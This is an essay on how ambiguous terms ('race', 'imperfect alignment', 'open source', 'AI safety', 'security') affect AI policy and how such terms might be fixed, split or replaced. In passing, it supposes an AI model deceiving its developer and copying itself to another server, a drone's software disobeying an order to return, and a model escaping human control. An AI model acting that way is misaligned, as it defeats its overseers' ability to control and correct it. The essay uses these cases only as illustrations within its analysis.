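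In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the original study in German with 115 people. They found the effect with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, after leaving out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included those answers, the effect was no longer significant. Wording probably changes some people's views about crime, but by a few percentage points, not 18. Reviews that pool many studies of metaphor also find small average effects that vary a lot.

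### Experiments on the AI race

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the word "race" while keeping the policy question the same. The closest study of lawmakers is *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, the researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly sending each one a story about AI, expert information about it, or basic background on the organisation that sent the email. Some messages concerned economics and geopolitics, including competition between the US and China, while others concerned social harms, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

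Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the basic message, but legislators were just as interested in social harms as in economics and geopolitics. The researchers counted clicks and webinar registrations, so we don't know whether anyone changed their view of a policy. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an earlier survey experiment on the general public, found that most messages about a US–China arms race had little effect.

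Recent experiments have mostly varied the competition itself, not how it is described. In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind helped push people towards unsafe choices. This is evidence that real races encourage risk-taking, but everyone played under the same competitive rules, so it doesn't show what happens when somebody calls a situation a race. Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* varied who owned a technology in a pilot with 199 Americans, who were less keen to encourage its use if the owner was foreign.

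Polls give a rough idea of how the public responds when the trade-off is explicit. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 gave US leadership in AI the highest possible score for importance. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many people evidently want the US to lead, but not if that means giving up stricter rules. People in other competing countries also want rules. In the seven-country survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulating AI was highest in China, the UK and the US.

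Researchers could test the effect of the word itself by describing the same bill to some officials as part of "a race with China" and to others as part of "a contest to sell more AI abroad". They would need many officials, about 660 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between 61% and 53%.

### The race and state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium's supporters constantly invoked China. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace them in innovation", and a lobbyist who warned that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the moratorium included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

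The first condition holds because people in Washington were using "race" for several contests that year. The second holds only in part. Fifty sets of rules could slow American companies down in an ordinary commercial race, so the claim that a moratorium would help them doesn't depend on shifting between meanings of "race". The argument does depend on that shift when the benefit of a moratorium has to outweigh whatever the state laws protect. It is easy to show that a commercial race exists, but the benefit of winning it is modest, and a listener who imagines a race for lasting dominance will think the benefit is much larger.

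On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Whatever the senators believed about the race, they didn't block state laws, so the word did not mislead them in the way its critics feared. The earlier House vote is harder to judge because the moratorium was a small part of an enormous bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was there, and any member who hadn't noticed it can't have relied on an argument for it. The verdict for the House vote is therefore "not shown".

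President Trump then pursued much the same aim by executive order. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a draft leaked on 20 November and the White House apparently paused it, while Congress again failed to pass a moratorium. Trump signed the order on 11 December, and it was published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he writes that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He tells the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it finds onerous.

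This time the decision-maker stated the argument as a reason, which is decent evidence for the third condition. The fourth is the problem. The order makes three complaints about state laws that have nothing to do with China:

- Fifty different regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups.
- Some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models.
- Some laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

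Trump could have signed the same order on these grounds even if China had no AI industry. The timing also suggests another motive. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, notes that California had enacted significant AI laws that autumn, which gave companies a new reason to want federal help.

The order also asks for a federal law that would leave states free to protect children and to set rules for their own use of AI. If Trump had thought that any rule that slowed companies down might ruin America's future, he would have had little reason to exempt these state rules. The exceptions look more like ordinary political bargaining, so the verdict on the order is also "not shown".

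Better evidence of reliance comes from 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an order that would have created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models 90 days before release. Trump cancelled it hours before the signing ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China", and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he signed a version with 30 days instead of 90.

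Decision-makers rarely give their reasons so plainly on the day. The argument may well have lost the government 60 days of testing, although it didn't stop the programme. But the argument works even if "race" and "lead" each have only one sense. If the best Chinese models are only a few months behind, a 90-day wait matters in a contest simply to have the best model. Someone could still think Trump weighed the drawbacks badly, but that would be a disagreement about the drawbacks rather than a confusion about a word.

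### Words or interests?

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret that people in Washington could get anything done if they attached "the word China" to it. On this view, words drive policy. Gilad Abiri, by contrast, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the case for dropping safety rules survives because it serves powerful interests, namely companies that would rather be free than accountable and politicians who like simple stories.

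The Senate vote is hard for both views to explain. The moratorium's supporters had attached the word "China" to it, and much of the industry wanted it, yet only one senator voted to keep it. Someone who thinks interests decide policy can answer that other interests won, since 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium and governors like to keep their powers. That is plausible, but if we credit every result to whichever interest won, no result could count against the theory, and it doesn't explain much.

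People who accept that there is an AI race still want different policies, which suggests that the word "race" doesn't settle policy. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that legislators in both parties use the race to justify very different positions. Representative Andy Barr invoked it while discussing China's new coal-fired power plants. The Heritage Foundation article *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* uses it to argue for regulation. It argues that China can compel people to adopt AI while America has to persuade them, and that people are more willing to trust AI when rules govern it.

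Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite the "war on drugs" as a sign that metaphors matter outside the laboratory. After Ronald Reagan declared it, American drug sentences became longer, and the incarceration rate has since more than quadrupled. But a president who already wants longer sentences has a good reason to call the problem a war, so the metaphor may have been chosen to support a policy he already favored.

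Interests don't explain everything either. Companies that want fewer rules make arguments about China because they need support from people who gain nothing from deregulation and want a reason they can defend in public. Some people who repeat the argument also sincerely believe it. Interests probably explain a lot about who promotes an ambiguous word, but the word may affect how many others go along. Judging by the experiments, this effect is probably small, so it would matter most when a decision is close or few people are paying attention. The word is more likely to have changed a detail such as the number of days in a draft order than the result of a 99–1 vote.

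### "Imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson add "between humans and AI" in brackets when they quote his sentence, which makes it seem to be about models that don't do what people want.

The memo doesn't define "imperfect alignment." Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" once each elsewhere, both times to mean that one plan or policy agrees with another. The phrase might therefore mean that offices shouldn't wait until all their plans match. The rest of the paragraph fits that reading, because it is about how fast the department learns and adopts new tools.

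Other parts of the memo fit Arbel and Tokson's reading better. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, which is how the department would discover that a model disobeys its operators. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks". Many readers will also take "alignment" in its technical sense in a document about AI. Arbel and Tokson's reading may well be right, but the added words make it look more certain than it is.

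The first condition holds if Hegseth meant the technical sense here, and we can't be sure that he did. The second condition fails whichever sense he meant, because neither the advice "don't wait for every office to agree" nor the judgement about risk "don't wait for models that reliably obey" depends on the other for support. The judgement about risk is much more serious, and Hegseth offers no evidence for it, such as how often models disobey or what happens when they do. Its fault is therefore lack of support, not equivocation.

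We can check the last two conditions by deleting the sentence about alignment and seeing which orders lose their justification. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release, monthly reports on deployment speed, and a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He justifies all of these orders by the need for speed in a military race, so none would lose its justification, and the verdict is "not shown".

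The phrase could still mislead someone who later has to act on it. Suppose the board is deciding whether to waive a test that checks if a drone's software obeys an order to return. A member who thinks "imperfect alignment" refers to disobedient models will read the sentence as permission to skip the test, while one who thinks it refers to disagreement between offices will see nothing in it about the test. Anyone judging whether the phrase did harm should therefore look at the waivers and the reasons the board gave for them.

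The administration has since used clearer language. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a later standard that requires AI to be reliable, robust in unexpected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent, and controllable. A board member who has read this standard would find it harder to argue that the drone doesn't need to return when ordered to.

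### "Open source" AI

In software, "open source" has had a fairly settled meaning since 1998, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, published its definition. Roughly, it means that anyone may use, study, change and share the program for any purpose. AI models are harder to classify because a model's behaviour depends on its weights and training data as well as its code. In October 2024 the OSI published a definition for AI. Developers don't have to release all the training data, but they must release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

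Companies often use the label more loosely, for any model whose weights people can download. Meta has called its Llama models open source, but the licence for Llama 3 bans some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The OSI says Llama is not open source. Arbel and Tokson nevertheless give Llama as an example of "open-source release", so the looser sense has spread beyond Meta's marketing.

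The distinction has legal consequences in the European Union. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, most providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties. A company might therefore argue:

- The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties.
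- Our model is open source.
- Therefore our model is exempt.

If the model's licence is restricted, this is a clear equivocation, and it meets the first two conditions more plainly than either of the other cases does. The first premise uses "open source" in the Act's sense, which requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and requires the provider to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The second premise uses the company's looser sense.

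There is much less evidence that regulators have accepted the argument. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines disqualify licences that allow only research or limit the number of users. The label often makes no difference for the largest models, because the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 was well above that threshold.

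The verdict for the regulators is "not shown", but the evidence suggests that the word didn't mislead the legislators who wrote the exemption earlier. If it had, they might have heard about the benefits of fully open software and given the same privileges to models whose training data is secret, without noticing the difference. The Act's preamble suggests that they did notice. It explains that an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, and for that reason the Act still requires these providers to publish a summary of the data and have a copyright policy. The legislators also can't have confused their sense of the word with the OSI's definition for AI, which didn't exist yet.

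Customers have less protection because officials don't check the label for them. A start-up that picks a model because it is "open source" and never reads the licence may learn about its restrictions only when a much larger company wants to buy the start-up.

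## Choosing whether to fix, split or replace a term, with "AI safety" as the example

A company that calls its model "open source" although the licence bans some uses has given its customers a word they can't rely on. People can repair a word like that in four ways:

- Fix one sense by stipulation. A buyer's contract might say that "open source" means whatever meets the Open Source Initiative's definition.
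- Split the word with qualifiers, such as "open source in the OSI's sense" and "open source in Meta's sense".
- Replace it. Many people already say "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download.
- Drop it and describe the thing: "You can download the weights, but the licence bans some uses."

They can also leave the term as it is, which is sensible if the ambiguity hasn't misled anyone making a decision. Every remedy takes effort, and a new term may be no clearer than the old one.

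### What to ask of a remedy

Carnap set four tests for an explication, his name for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He illustrated them with the word "fish," which once covered sea creatures in general, including whales, until biologists narrowed it to cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills.

- Similarity: the new concept should stay close to the old one. Herring are still fish, though whales aren't.
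- Exactness: the rules for applying it should be clear. A biologist can check for gills.
- Fruitfulness: it should support general conclusions. Knowing that an animal is a fish in the new sense tells us how it breathes, which "lives in the sea" does not.
- Simplicity: it should be no more complicated than it needs to be.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that already satisfy the other three criteria. Those three can conflict, as when biologists gave up some similarity by excluding whales from the category of fish.

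Carnap was thinking of science, where a fruitful concept is one that helps to state general laws, but few people need "AI safety" for that. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, asks more broadly what a word lets us do that we couldn't do as well without it. The answer determines what would count as an improvement. Doctors need the concept of death to know when to stop treatment, and relatives need it to know when to hold a funeral. A rough concept was good enough until artificial respiration and organ transplants made borderline cases common, so an improved one has to settle them. A slur does its job too well, so success there means that people stop treating others in the way it encourages. Thomasson adds that a word may have several functions and that they needn't benefit everyone.

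People also have to adopt the remedy. They follow a rule of language partly because they expect others to follow it and to correct them if they don't, so Thomasson draws on research into how social norms change. A change is more likely to succeed if it is small, there is a workable alternative to the old habit, and people with some authority go first. "Homophobic", which a psychologist introduced in 1969, had the advantage that its familiar parts made its meaning easy to guess. It also suggested that the problem lay with people who felt an aversion to homosexuality, not with gay people.

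The four remedies differ greatly in how much they depend on other people. Anyone can describe a thing without others' agreement, but fixing one sense of a term for a whole field requires nearly everyone in it to cooperate.

Another drawback of replacing a word is that people respond to the word itself as well as to its meaning. In the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues, the philosopher Herman Cappelen points out that same-sex couples who wanted the word "marriage" would not have settled for "zwagglebuggle", even with identical legal rights. Keeping an old word also connects a discussion to earlier ones. Someone who publishes on terrorism under a newly invented name will not reach most of the people looking for work on terrorism.

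### Does a new definition change the subject?

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept with a new, exact one changes the subject and doesn't solve the problem people stated with the old one. This can happen outside philosophy too. Suppose a charity wants to pay for neglected work on catastrophic risk, so it asks whether AI safety is short of money. A consultant defines "AI safety" to include all research on bias and privacy, finds five times as much spending as the charity expected, and reports that the field is well funded. The charity still doesn't know whether work on catastrophic risk is neglected.

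Cappelen replies that people can stay on one topic while the meaning of a word varies a little. If a teacher says "Jill is smart" relative to her classmates and a professor says it relative to physicists, we can report that both said Jill is smart. Thomasson, in the same volume, replies that a redefinition stays on topic if the word keeps doing the same job. If one purpose of "marriage" is to give close relationships legal protection, extending it to same-sex couples serves that purpose better than the old definition did. Cappelen doubts that words have functions we can state informatively, since the obvious function of "salmon" is to pick out salmon. Thomasson answers by asking what we would lose without the word. Without "marriage", Americans would lose a way to assign some 3,000 legal rights and obligations.

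Thomasson's reply is more useful to someone choosing a definition. Cappelen's test doesn't reveal the mistake, because we could report that the charity and the consultant were both talking about AI safety. We can find the mistake by asking what the charity needed the term for. The consultant could have avoided it by giving separate figures for catastrophic risk and for everything else.

### Can anyone control what a word means?

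Cappelen also thinks that nobody controls what words mean, because meaning depends on how people first introduced a word, often long ago, and on countless later uses that nobody has recorded. He still recommends trying to improve our concepts, just as people discuss poverty in Bangladesh without expecting the discussion to end it.

One of his examples is the US Supreme Court, which treated corporations as persons without changing what "person" means in ordinary English. Thomasson answers that the change was too large to catch on in everyday speech, but it did change the legal standing of corporations. Institutions often have this kind of limited control. The American psychiatric manual's definition of depression never displaced the everyday one, so people say "clinical depression" when they mean the manual's sense. By contrast, "bipolar disorder" had no competing everyday meaning.

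The history of "alignment" fits both views. About a dozen people in an email thread could change how they used the word, but they couldn't stop companies and journalists from using it differently. Cappelen is probably right about English as a whole, but a ministry can define a term in its own grant rules without controlling how everyone else uses it.

### How "AI safety" became a broad label

People who worried that AI might cause human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. By one insider's account, they wanted to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, set out a technical agenda about "unintended and harmful behavior" in real-world systems, a description that doesn't mention extinction.

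The broad label "AI safety" caught on, and researchers with no particular interest in extinction began to use it for their work. One of them was among the first research directors at the UK's AI Safety Institute. People who cared about extinction then needed a narrower name again, and some adopted "AI existential safety".

They had earlier tried a different split, between "short-term" and "long-term" safety. This grouped fairness with car crashes, although different people worked on them, and implied that any danger of extinction was far off. Someone who expected superintelligence within five years couldn't use the terms without seeming to contradict themselves. A qualifier should name the kind of harm or its cause, and not rely on a disputed forecast.

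Many people now define "AI safety" broadly but use it narrowly. *What Is AI Safety?* gives the example of Wikipedia's article, which defined the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then described it as particularly concerned with existential risks. Philosophers distinguish the *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from the *operative* one, which actually guides their use. Asking researchers for a definition will reveal only their manifest concept, so to find the operative one we would have to look at which papers their conferences accept.

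### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. People later extended the concept *vertically*, to milder cases where the act was unintentional or happened only once, and *horizontally*, to new kinds of cases involving adults in offices and messages online.

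*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the meaning of "safety" in discussions of AI has expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder harm. The paper starts from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial machinery, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. It describes two horizontal extensions, to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democratic institutions, and to existential risk. It also describes a vertical extension to milder harm to mental health. Safety science already covered severe psychological injury, but researchers now also propose testing chatbots for their effect on users' emotional wellbeing.

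Their evidence consists of quotations from governments, researchers and institutes, not counts of how often people used the word in each sense. The quotations show that the wide senses exist, but they are weaker evidence that one group's concept grew over time, because the people who took up "AI safety" around 2015 didn't start from industrial standards. *What Is AI Safety?* reports that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase itself. Existential risk is therefore an addition to the industrial concept of safety, but it was part of AI safety discussions from the start, and emotional wellbeing came later. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing two settings, not only two periods.

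Whether extinction is a new *kind* of harm is also debatable, since safety engineers have always tried to prevent deaths. Fearnley and Habli have a better case when they point out that existential risk includes people surviving but losing control of their future, which factory inspectors don't check for.

They take no position on whether the creep is good or bad overall. A wider concept encourages developers to look for harms that older checklists leave out. It may also improve *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Once "safe" can mean many things, the developer has to specify which harms the argument covers.

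If "safety" is defined too broadly, the term may no longer help people decide what to do. After the UK's 2023 AI summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and for workers who lose their jobs. The comparison is fair in that agencies need limits to their work, but somebody still has to deal with discrimination, and in the United States a different agency does.

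### Safety, security and 安全

In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents, such as brake failure, and "security" protection from people who mean harm, such as thieves. AI blurs the distinction. If a model deceives its developer and copies itself to another server, it is acting as an attacker would, even though no human attacker is involved.

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also promised that the institute's work "won't change".

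These two statements can both be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before. Fearnley and Habli quote an earlier description of the institute that counted "biased outputs and reasoning" among the things relevant to safety, so bias had been within its stated scope. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start, so the new name may have described its existing work more accurately. Comparing the tests the institute published before and after February 2025 would help to settle this. Its 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's ability to carry out simulated cyberattacks would have fit either name.

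"Security" didn't give the institute a much sharper boundary either. In a written statement ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Risks from the models are close to what many researchers call safety. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute took the change as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI, which "security" can also suggest.

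The United States dropped "safety" without adopting "security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Britain had just chosen the word "security" to sound serious, but Lutnick thought others had used it as a pretext. He still wanted the center to look for "vulnerabilities and threats" in AI systems. It stayed within the government's standards agency, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact for testing.

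Observers disagreed about what the American change meant. Carvao (2025) called it a shift from reducing long-term risk to competing and moving fast. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relays the view that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Both wrote soon after the announcement, when there was little evidence besides words. The center's budget, staff and list of tests would be better evidence of its priorities than its name.

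Chinese speakers often use one word, 安全 (*ānquán*), where English speakers have to choose between "safety" and "security", as they did between "safety risks" and "security risks" in Xi's remarks in Shenzhen. 食品安全 is food safety, 国家安全 is national security, and 人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". If a translator used 安全 for both of the British institute's names, the old and new names would be the same in Chinese.

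Chinese speakers can be more specific, usually by adding a qualifier. 功能安全 is "functional safety", the engineers' term for equipment that responds correctly when something fails, and 信息安全 is "information security". A translator who can't tell which sense a speaker intended should keep 安全 in brackets after the English word. Negotiators can do better by naming the danger, such as a model escaping human control or a criminal stealing its weights, because those descriptions are clear in both languages.

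### Three views of what the field should cover

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would then belong to the field as much as research on superintelligence. The definition still excludes some ethical work on AI, such as asking whether a government's use of an algorithm is legitimate or how AI could improve political representation, because those questions aren't mainly about harm.

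They compare this definition with two others. One limits "AI safety" to catastrophic harm from future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They ask which concept best explains what existing AI safety projects have in common, and which would do most to reduce harm.

On the first question, they point out that much of the field's technical work, such as research on how models process information or handle hostile inputs, can help with both small and large harms. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, which is that its training text contained similar material. Limiting the definition to catastrophes would separate these two effects of one cause, and limiting it to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which has been central to the field.

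For the second question, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and advisers purely by how much they would reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. The first should do best at reducing harm, because the other two will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first community need not neglect catastrophic risk. Work on that risk would lose only its *automatic* priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it doesn't.

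The first argument is convincing about what the projects share. The second assumes that the first community is good at judging which projects prevent the most harm, but a definition can't give people that skill. A funder comparing a measurable fall in unfair hiring decisions with a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure, may choose the hiring project simply because it can see the result.

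The argument also considers only one community at a time. Cardiologists don't treat broken legs, but patients with broken legs still get treated because other doctors do it. If people in AI ethics deal with bias, a narrow AI safety field needn't leave more harm in the world. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a minister who wants advice on "AI safety" will invite only people with that label. That is plausible, and someone could check it by comparing the guest lists of official meetings with the harms discussed there.

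The advantage of the engineering view is that it is exact. Engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide what level of risk is acceptable for a given use. International standards already set out how to do this for electronic systems and cars. The main weakness of the engineering view is that traditional safety engineering has no real precedent for a machine that pursues its own goals.

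Many advocates of engineering would accept this, since they want AI researchers to learn from safety engineering, not to exclude everyone who uses other methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticize the stronger claim. Their main example of it is a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that engineering methods would bring together researchers on bias and researchers on extreme risks. So Harding and Kirk-Giannini largely agree with Weidinger and colleagues about which harms matter and disagree mainly about methods.

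People who want to keep the term for catastrophic risk can argue that they need a label that helps them find colleagues, attract money and explain to officials why the problem is urgent, and that a label that also covers car crashes and rude chatbots does this badly. Adding a qualifier such as "existential" would meet that need. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. The dispute is therefore also about whether people who work on existential risk should share conferences, teams and funders with people who work on other AI harms. Their case is weaker here, since a qualifier can mark out a topic without separating it from the rest of the field, just as heart surgeons have their own name but work in the same hospitals as other doctors.

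All three views are about a research field, while Fearnley and Habli mainly ask what makes a *system* safe. The two questions can have different answers. Research on biased hiring software may belong to AI safety, but a factory manager who asks whether a robot arm is safe wants to know whether it will hit someone.

### Scoring the remedies

The table below scores each remedy for "AI safety" as the name of a field, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). "Fix" means stipulating that the term covers all harm from AI, "split" means using qualifiers such as "existential safety" and "product safety", and "replace" means switching to "AI security". "Fruitfulness" means how well the result serves the term's users, a criterion that combines Carnap's test with Thomasson's. The scores are judgements, and readers with different purposes may want to change them.

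| Remedy | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | Adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Split | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Replace | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Drop and describe | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Fixing "AI safety" to its broad sense scores 0 for exactness because "harm" is open-ended, and 0 for adoption because people who use the narrow senses would have to give them up. Replacing the term scores slightly higher on adoption because a government can quickly rename its institute, but "security" is about as ambiguous as "safety". Splitting the term ranks first because each group keeps a recognisable name for its work and readers can see how the topics are related.

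The ranking changes if one criterion is essential. A contract needs an option that scores 2 for exactness, so the parties should drop the term and describe what the supplier must test. An institute's name needs an option that scores 2 for simplicity, which leaves only fixing and replacing, with replacing slightly ahead. Neither makes the institute's remit clear, so it should also publish a list of the harms it works on.

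The scores also depend on the size of the audience. Someone writing a single report can stipulate a sense without anyone else's agreement, which raises the adoption score for fixing from 0 to 2. If the writer also lists the harms the term covers, exactness rises to 1 and the total to 7, the same as splitting. Fixing is then better if the report needs only one sense, and splitting is better if it has to compare work on bias with work on extinction.

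## What happened when the US government renamed AI "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs the few million people who work for the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The one-word term "superintelligence" already meant something else. Attempts to fix the meaning of a word for a whole field usually fail because nobody has to cooperate, but a president can give orders to the executive branch. The order is a good test of how far authority can change a language, because we know when it began, which documents it covers and what people said before.

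### The older word

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines, which could then design even better ones. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

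Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the modern word popular. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes a chess program, however well it plays.

The meaning of "superintelligence" was already getting looser before the government took up the word. In 2025 companies began to use it for what they were building. Sam Altman wrote that June that OpenAI was, before anything else, a "superintelligence research company". Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised people "personal superintelligence" to help with their own goals. Microsoft wrote of "medical superintelligence", although a system could diagnose illness better than any doctor and be bad at everything else.

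The older sense of "superintelligence" was still clear enough for people to organise around. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did not want to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters.

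### What the order changes

According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, the new name applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The old term stays in statutes. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. The instruction applies only as far as the law permits, and it does not cover Congress, the courts or the states.

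The order also directs the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". It is unclear what that requires, since an official who gets a letter about artificial intelligence presumably still has to answer it. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which quotes this sentence, points out that the order gives agencies no deadline for switching. A web page that still says "AI" therefore shows how quickly an agency is making the change, and is weak evidence that anyone is disobeying.

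The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. It also describes these systems as perceiving their environments, automatically turning those perceptions into models, and using the models to produce options for information or action.

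The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, reprinted the definition for grant applicants in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its second sentence begins "[Super] intelligence systems use machine and human-based inputs". NIH put "Super" in square brackets because it was quoting a statute that still says "Artificial".

Trump's order replaced the word "AI" without changing the concept. On the day he signed it, "Super Intelligence" came to cover exactly the systems the executive branch had called AI. Conceptual engineers often do the reverse, keeping a word and improving the concept behind it.

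That could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the proposal must also address possible changes to existing statutory references to AI and any further executive action. No draft seems to have become public by early December, but Kratsios was to submit it to the president, so he may have met the deadline without publishing the text.

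Wiley expected the draft to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In it, Kratsios praised the economic and scientific opportunities of SI and opposed new international bodies that might hold it back. These policy aims give little help in deciding whether a spam filter should count as SI.

### The case for the new name

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The complaint has some merit, because "artificial" is ambiguous. Artificial light is real light that people make, but artificial flowers aren't flowers. Researchers use the word in the first sense, but a newcomer could easily take it in the second.

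The administration also argues that the name no longer fits the technology. John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer research workshop at Dartmouth College, and the White House says the phrase implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The order says today's leading systems "amplify human ingenuity" and make new things possible in science and medicine. These systems certainly do more than anyone could show in 1955, and the term's use in that proposal is no reason to keep it forever.

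A defender could add that names don't have to be accurate descriptions. Smartphones aren't smart, and hardly anyone is confused.

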